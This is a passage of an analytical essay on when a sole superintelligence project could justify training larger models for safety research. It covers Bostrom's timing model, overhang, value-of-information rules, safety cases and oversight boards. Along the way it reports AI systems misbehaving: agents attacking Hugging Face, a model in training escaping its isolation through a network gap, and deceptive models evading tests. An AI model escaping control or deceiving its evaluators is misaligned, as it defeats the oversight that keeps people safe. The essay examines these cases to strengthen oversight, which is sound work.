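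His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, and would live about 1,400 more years on average. If it went badly, with probability x, everyone would die at once. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

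which is true whenever the risk of extinction is below about 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on the medical promise. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom calls the yearly death rate before superintelligence m₀ and the rate afterwards m₁. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. Life expectancy is then highest if people launch after

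t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait 9.4 years. If it starts at 20 percent, they should wait about eight months, and if it starts at 5 percent they should not wait at all. Very slow safety progress usually favors launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favors it because a short wait is enough.

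However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 years to live by assuming that 2.5 percent of them die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are still young. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age. If it averaged 1 percent during the wait, the optimal wait under the formula would be about eight and a half years in the 20 percent case, not eight months. This correction is rough, but it suggests that even someone who accepts Bostrom's values should wait longer than his numbers imply.

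In a more elaborate model, he assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". With such a windfall, the best plan ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it.

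The windfall would still be available if the project built the system ten years later, after ten more years of ordinary safety research, so it is not a safety reason to scale up quickly. The only reason to hurry is that people are dying or want the benefits sooner. The models also assume that the risk of an AI catastrophe arises at launch. Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous when nearly superintelligent systems appear, but not that the system might escape while researchers are studying it. If building the system is itself dangerous, a project that builds it quickly and then pauses has taken part of the risk by the time it pauses.

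The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper for considering only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the vast number of future people who would never live if humanity died out. Häggström also thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a large chance that everyone is killed. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

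In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom openly considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. A reply that appears to be his in the paper's LessWrong discussion says he wouldn't argue that this is the correct point of view. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. That seems too harsh, since a calculation can be useful even if it leaves something out. But a project can't base its decision on this one without also counting future generations, who are the main reason to fear extinction more than an equal number of ordinary deaths.

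Consent matters even among people alive today because their interests differ. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. No single date is best for everyone, so whoever chooses the date also decides whose interests come first.

For most of the paper, Bostrom writes as if someone could choose the date of superintelligence, though he admits that nobody has such control. A sole project would come close to having it, so his analysis is more relevant to that project than to any company today. If a sole project paused, the work would not pass to a less careful competitor, which is one of the ways he says a pause could go wrong. But he adds that a single dominant actor might keep postponing the launch forever, which competition would probably prevent.

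Of the four reasons, only this one becomes stronger without rivals, because a sole project can count the benefits in full, just as it must count the harm. If the benefits are as large as Bostrom hopes, they could outweigh a great deal of risk.

The medical benefits are still not safety benefits, and a project that scales up for medicine should say that this is its reason. If it calls the scale-up safety research, reviewers will ask whether the research needs a larger model, when they should be asking how much extinction risk a cure for aging is worth and who should decide. They should also ask whether existing AI systems could deliver some of the same medicine. Bostrom himself writes that an anti-aging breakthrough without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years, because most people alive today would live to the end of it.

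### Would a pause cause a sudden jump?

Researchers call the last worry *overhang*, meaning capability that people could quickly create with resources they have already built up. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts imagines a worldwide ban on AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can suddenly train much larger models, and years of progress may arrive in a few months. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

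A reader's comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* gives a rough estimate of this effect. If three new generations of chips came out during a three-year pause, each about four times as good as the last, the same money would buy about 64 times as much computing power at the end. The post itself says people use overhang to support two different claims, that a pause would do more harm than good and the weaker claim that it would help less than it seems to. If a five-year pause delayed dangerous AI by only three years because developers then caught up quickly, the weaker claim would be true, but the delay might still be worthwhile.

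Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. If that is right, the lack of overhangs in other technologies is only weak evidence that AI won't have one.

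AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple predictions of what a leading laboratory would do after a pause. The laboratory might catch up with where it would have been, or it might continue at its old pace and stay behind by the length of the pause. The post's own prediction is in between. If the laboratory has rivals, the outcome depends partly on them, because a laboratory that resumed slowly would soon lose its lead.

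If a sole project pauses for three years and ends up with 64 times as much computing power, it can choose how quickly to use the increase. It could use all of it in its first new model, or it could spread the six doublings over another three years, one every six months, and test each model thoroughly. If it controls the supply of hardware, it can also build fewer chips during the pause, much as Davidson proposed for an agreement between America and China.

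A single safety-motivated scale-up would do little to prevent a jump. It would close the gap between what the chips could do and what developers had already done, but the gap would grow again unless the project kept scaling up as fast as its hardware improved. That is an argument against pausing at all, regardless of what researchers would learn from any particular model.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited overhang in 2023 as a reason to advance quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware himself. His conduct doesn't prove the argument wrong, but it does draw attention to another way to avoid a large stock of unused chips. Instead of using the chips sooner, developers can make fewer of them. A sole project that controls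 the hardware can make that choice for the whole industry, which a single company among many can't do.

The worry is more serious if the project controls its own training runs but not the world's chips. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern them. Those people would be latent rivals, like a secret laboratory or a government that leaves a treaty, and the project would need evidence of when they could start. Training a larger model now would not take away their chips, and if someone stole or published that model, those people would have something dangerous to run.

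## What a sole project must show before it scales for safety

A company with close rivals can defend a new model by arguing that it is not much worse than the models its rivals are about to release. The leaders of a sole project must instead ask whether a model is worth creating at all, whether they need it now, and whether it has to be so large.

In a sole project, the burden of proof also shifts from critics to the people who want to create the capability, who have to justify it to everyone else. In a race, a critic who wants one company to stop has to explain what good that would do when the capability is coming anyway.

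In a good explanation, the project would name a safety question and a decision that depends on the answer. It would show that it can't answer the question with existing models and that it has chosen the smallest model that would let it do so. It would also account for the full risk, give a reason for acting now, limit what anyone may do with the finished model, and commit in advance to conditions for stopping.

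Suppose a sole project has a training method that keeps its current models honest, and hopes to build a more capable model for public use in two years. One of its teams asks to train a model now, using four times as much computing power as any existing model used. The team wants to find out whether the method still works at that size or the model learns to deceive people. Nobody else would build such a model within two years. The numbers are illustrative.

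### A question with a decision attached

A project could justify any number of larger models by saying it needs them to study deception, because that research has no endpoint. The team should ask a question it can finish answering, such as whether its honesty method still works at four times the computing power. The answer matters because in two years the project will have to choose between relying on the method and postponing the public model for a year to develop a better one. If the leaders would rely on the method whatever the study found, the study would be useless to them. Reviewers can guard against this by having the leaders write down beforehand what they would do after each possible result.

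The *value of information* is how much it improves people's decisions on average. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the honesty method fails at the larger size. Releasing a model trained with a failed method would do 250 units of harm, and postponing the release would do 60. Without the study, the project would release the model, because the expected harm from relying on the method is 50 units (20 percent of 250), which is less than the harm from postponing.

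Suppose the team trains the larger model and tests it. The tests flag a deceptive model 90 percent of the time and an honest one 5 percent of the time. The project would then get a warning 22 percent of the time and postpone the release, which adds 13.2 units to the expected loss. There would also be a 2 percent chance that the model was deceptive and passed anyway, which adds 5 units. The study would cut the expected loss from 50 units to 18.2, so the information is worth 31.8 units.

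### The smallest model that can answer it

Under the necessity test, the team has to show that existing models can't answer its question, much as American virologists once had to show that no safer experiment could answer theirs. Existing models can't show directly what happens at a size nobody has reached, but researchers can deliberately train one to deceive and count how often their tests catch it. They should do this before asking for the larger model, which would hardly be worth studying with poor tests. If cheaper work answers part of the question, reviewers should count only the rest as a benefit of the larger model.

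Reviewers should also challenge the wording of the question, since a model with only twice the computing power might give a useful answer with less risk. For example, if the method would fail at the larger size, the smaller model might have a 60 percent chance of showing the failure.

In August 2026, after its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI tried smaller training runs before its largest planned one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the large run on hold while it used the smaller ones to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI meant these runs to prepare for the large one, but reviewers of a sole project would also want to know whether the smaller runs had made the large one unnecessary.

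### All of the risk

The team has to estimate the whole danger of its run, without subtracting the danger a rival would have created anyway. Developers usually present such an estimate in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A sole project would also need one before training, since a model can do harm before anyone deploys it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports this wider use. It argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

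*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model behaves well even though it could do great harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The team in the example can't argue that its model behaves well, because that is what it wants to find out. If the model might be capable of serious harm, the safety case has to rest mainly on control.

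OpenAI is in a similar position during training. It relies heavily on isolating its models at that stage because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Isolation can fail too. On September 20, a model in training used a gap in the network settings to get limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

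Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use and recommend lower limits for worse catastrophes. In the invented proposal, the run has a 0.05 percent chance of an accident that would do 4,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 2 units. The team must then add the harm from having the capability earlier. That harm depends on what the project does with the model.

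### When to start, what to allow and when to stop

The project doesn't need the answer for two years. If the study takes six months, the team could begin in 18 months and still finish in time. The capability would then exist six months before the answer is needed instead of 24, and researchers could use the extra time to improve their tests.

The team might reply that an early warning would give researchers time to develop a better honesty method before the release date. This could be a good reason to start now, but reviewers should ask why the researchers can't begin that work immediately, without the larger model. Reviewers should be more suspicious if the team cites idle chips or impatient staff, since neither has anything to do with what the project needs to learn.

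The project also has to decide what it will do with the model after the study. If it sold access and used the model to build the next one, each month of earlier capability might do 1 unit of net harm. Suppose it instead bans both uses, keeps the model on isolated machines, and deletes it after the study unless reviewers approve another purpose. The harm then falls only to 0.25 units a month, because someone could still steal the model and the staff would still know how to build another.

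The ban has to cover the next training run as well as products. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests, but hopes to train future models from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That may be a sensible use of an expensive model, but a sole project that had justified a model only as something to study would need new permission before training future models from its base.

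Finally, the team should state in advance which results would end the run. Some would be signs of danger, such as an attempt by the model to get around its isolation. Others would answer the team's question early. For example, if the half-trained model is already clearly deceiving people, the team has learned what it wanted to know and has no reason to finish. It should set these conditions before spending most of the money, because afterwards nearly everyone involved will want to continue.

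IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, and has since built a control room that can cut off its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer that can stop this quickly still needs to know when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a run immediately. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the team would have to present a safety case to an oversight board before training could resume.

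### The decision rule

The project should scale up only if the expected value of the information is greater than the accident risk plus the monthly net harm times the advance:

V > R + h × A

Here V is the value of the information, R is the expected harm from accidents, h is the net harm from each month of earlier capability, and A is the advance in months. If the benefits of earlier capability exceed its harms, h is negative, and the project could pass without learning anything. It would then be scaling for those benefits, not for safety.

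Because a project can pass and still have a better option, the table also includes the alternatives.

| Version of the proposal | V | R | h × A | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed, with limits on use | 31.8 | 2 | 6 | +23.8 |
| Twice the computing power instead of four times | 18.1 | 1 | 2.4 | +14.7 |
| No limits on use | 31.8 | 2 | 24 | +5.8 |
| Start in 18 months | 31.8 | 2 | 1.5 | +28.3 |
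| Deceptive model passes the tests 90 percent of the time | 1.4 | 2 | 6 | −6.6 |

The smaller model is safer, but in this case it misses too much to be the better choice. Starting later is better than starting now by 4.5 units, so to justify starting now, the team would have to show that having the answer early is worth at least that much.

The result depends most on how often a deceptive model would get past the tests. Halving or doubling any one of the other estimates would leave the net result positive. The proposal passes if a deceptive model would get past the tests less than about 73 percent of the time, but the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, because a model capable enough to be worth studying may also recognize the tests. Researchers can start to narrow this range by experimenting with existing models that they have trained to deceive, though a more capable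 model might get past the tests more often. The reviewers should send the proposal back until the team has run these experiments.

A sole project should also re-estimate how much it would lose by postponing the public model. A company in a race might put that loss at 60 units because customers would leave for a rival, but a sole project has no rival. If the loss were only 15 units, the project would postpone without any study, and the information would be worth just 6.7 units. The proposal would then fail by a small margin even with good tests, because a project that loses little by being careful gains less from finding out whether it could safely be less careful.

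### Ten small steps

Suppose the reviewers reject the proposal, and the team instead asks for ten runs in a row, each using 15 percent more computing power than the last. The tenth run would use about four times as much computing power as the original.

Ten runs can each pass review and still do net harm together if the reviewers miss some of the harm each time. This couldn't happen if each review counted everything, because the net result of the series is the sum of the ten separate results. Suppose each run yields a finding worth 3 units and does 4 units of harm, but the tests are too crude to detect half the harm. Each run then looks like a gain of 1 unit when it is really a loss of 1, so the series looks like a gain of 10 units when it is a loss of 10. Glover's bandits could have made the same mistake, since no villager noticed the loss of a single bean.

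The team might also claim much the same finding several times. Once it has trained the fifth model, the sixth may look like a routine upgrade that would be silly to refuse.

Developers' rules for repeating safety tests can miss a series like this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the companies set their thresholds for retesting in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. In 2025 OpenAI's threshold was a doubling, Anthropic's was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold increase. None of the ten runs comes close to doubling the effective compute of the run before it, but if the project measures from the last full set of tests, the fifth run triggers a new set.

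Even a fourfold threshold may be too wide. An older forum post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, notes that in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. The post infers that the risk could change within a threefold increase or less.

A *cumulative capability limit* measures every increase from a fixed starting point. Reviewers might approve a total increase of up to twice the original computing power, and each run would use up part of it. Once the project had used it all, it would have to stop and justify the whole series of runs, including why it shouldn't stop for good. Reviewers can limit accident risk the same way. A total limit of 0.1 percent would allow two runs like the one in the invented proposal.

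Computing power alone is a poor measure for such a limit, because better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, says that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass each limit. Altman and Brockman would base the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other tests.

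OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Only the second problem would affect a sole project, since it would have no other laboratories to compare itself with. Outsiders would also struggle to check its figures. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but nobody outside the company can verify them because they come from its internal code. A sole project would therefore need several measures, including some that outsiders could take themselves, and it should have to stop when it reached the limit on any of them.

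Altman and Brockman want the limits to rise as people gain confidence in safety methods. That is reasonable if the confidence comes from new evidence. But if reviewers raise the limit whenever the project reaches it, they are again approving one small step after another.

### Who has the expertise to judge?

When several companies work at the frontier, outside evaluators can hire former staff from any of them. A sole project might employ nearly everyone who understands its models. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a centralized American project might draft many or most of the staff of today's leading laboratories.

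She also warns against assuming that any expert in machine learning can judge its dangers. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She would look for reviewers at CAISI and at independent safety organizations such as METR and Redwood Research. But these groups gained their expertise partly because companies let them study frontier models. To stay competent, they would need lasting access to the sole project's models and enough computing power to repeat its experiments. They would also need outside funding.

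Reviewers need less expertise if they hear both sides. Clymer and colleagues recommend that they read a "risk case" alongside every safety case. Another team would write the risk case, making the best argument it could that the run was dangerous, and the developers would have to answer it. This works only if that team includes people who know the models well and don't depend on the project's director for promotion.

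Experts may be the right people to estimate that a run has a 0.05 percent chance of a terrible accident, but whether to accept that chance isn't a technical question, and they have no special authority to impose it on everyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 National Research Council report that distinguished assessing a risk from deciding how to manage it. She would give the project a team whose only job was to estimate the total risk at each stage. Altman and Brockman wrote that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, although InfoCom notes that they didn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

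### A board with the power to refuse

The board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes has the most power of any reviewers in these proposals. A team would have to present a safety case to the board before and after its main training run, before anyone inside the project used the model, and before the model got access to further systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

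She contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy but were not full members, and nobody had to follow their advice. She takes the membership rules partly from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but under her plan Congress would give the AI board the legal power to refuse a training run.

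Under the plan, the board would still choose the acceptable level of risk, and the project itself would develop many of the tests for measuring it. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

For a sole project, the plan's biggest gap is that she limits the board, as far as possible, to technical safety. Its members could refuse a dangerous run, but they wouldn't have to ask whether a run that looked safer was necessary or could wait. A safety case wouldn't answer that, because it only addresses whether a run is safe enough. The omission is easier to understand in her plan, which is for an American project competing with China, because the government would already have decided to build the technology. A sole project's board would have to consider whether each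 run was needed as well as whether it was safe.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In its September 28, 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

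The procedure includes some serious checks. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another Chinese news report, that someone from a different team must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time.

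Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company also chooses the acceptable level of risk and decides whether it needs the training run. Its internal oversight bodies and auditors would get access to the safety case, but no veto is mentioned for them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company uses or releases a model.

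In November OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The company wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, wording that does not promise either step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company's leaders to reject the advisory group's recommendations.

Zvi called the September guidelines a good list to aim for. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that no single level of management held them all. But he doubts that following every item would give a developer a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, partly because a list of known risks can always omit a risk.

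### Outside evaluators who work inside

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same kind of access as its employees. Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with this access could see how a company reached its conclusions, as well as the finished document it chose to show them.

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce has six weeks to evaluate the company's alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

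Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR proposed a broader survey of misalignment than OpenAI agreed to, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

This falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set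 standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, who can ask to speak to more people.

The evaluators may still find something important, and OpenAI didn't have to invite them. But OpenAI has the final say over what they may study, and they report on its training runs but can't block one. Zvi points out that none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. That check would matter even more in a sole project, since no competitor's researchers would be looking for the same flaws.

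### Would the test stop useful research?

A team can't ask in advance about a failure that nobody has imagined, yet such failures may be the most important to find. In 2026, OpenAI employees trying out a model built for very long tasks saw it fail in ways that existing tests had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to write new tests and improve the model's alignment, and restored limited access. If a review had required a precise question beforehand, OpenAI might not have learned any of this.

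Reviewers can use past scale-ups to estimate the chance of a surprise. If a quarter of them had revealed an unexpected failure that changed how developers built or used their models, reviewers could assume a similar chance when judging the value of the next one. They should also check what produced each discovery. OpenAI found these failures by letting people use a model for long tasks, so its experience is better evidence for careful trials than for training ever larger models.

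Most safety research would never go to the reviewers because it uses existing models. It can also continue while a large run is on hold. During its pause in August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. Many jobs still had to wait until engineers could move them, and Help Net Security reports that the tighter security caused considerable expense and delay.

The test would sometimes block a run that would have been worth the risk. A sole project can correct that mistake by approving the run a year later, although people may suffer from the delay if the research would have helped them. Approving a run that should have been blocked is harder to correct. The project can delete the model, but it can't recover a stolen copy or make its staff forget how to build another.

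### Would the project apply it honestly?

A sole project has less reason to cheat than a company in a race. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, one advantage of a centralized project is that it could set a single standard for pausing without worrying that the least careful company would get ahead. But its leaders may still want the prestige of a new model, and its scientists may still be curious. The project would also have no competitor to lose customers to if it chose numbers to suit itself.

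Competition has helped a little with honesty. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, and a sole project would have no rival to embarrass it into making one. But OpenAI had several rivals in November and still didn't give its evaluators the access Altman had promised.

Losing rivals would probably do more damage to dissent. Zvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three have since argued that the evaluators' terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Researchers who leave OpenAI can look for similar work at another frontier company, but someone who lost a job at a sole project might have nowhere else to do that work, and colleagues would know it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting an anonymous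 dissenter speak through a representative, with the right to appeal.

The project can also make its honesty easier to check by giving an outside body, before each run, its predictions of what it will learn and which decision will change. That body could then compare the predictions with what happened. A team that had promised an important finding from each of ten runs and delivered only one would have trouble getting an eleventh approved. This check doesn't work for rare accidents. If a team put the risk of disaster at 0.05 percent a run and the true figure was 2 percent, the project would probably get through thirty runs without a disaster to reveal the error.

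To make that estimate, reviewers have to examine the safeguards directly, so they need access that the project can't withdraw when it dislikes their conclusions. A legislature could make this access a condition of the project's budget, and the members of a joint project could make it a condition of their consent. A national government that answers to neither may refuse to grant it. Outsiders then can't verify the numbers in the decision rule and have no reason to accept the project's claim that the scale-up is for safety.
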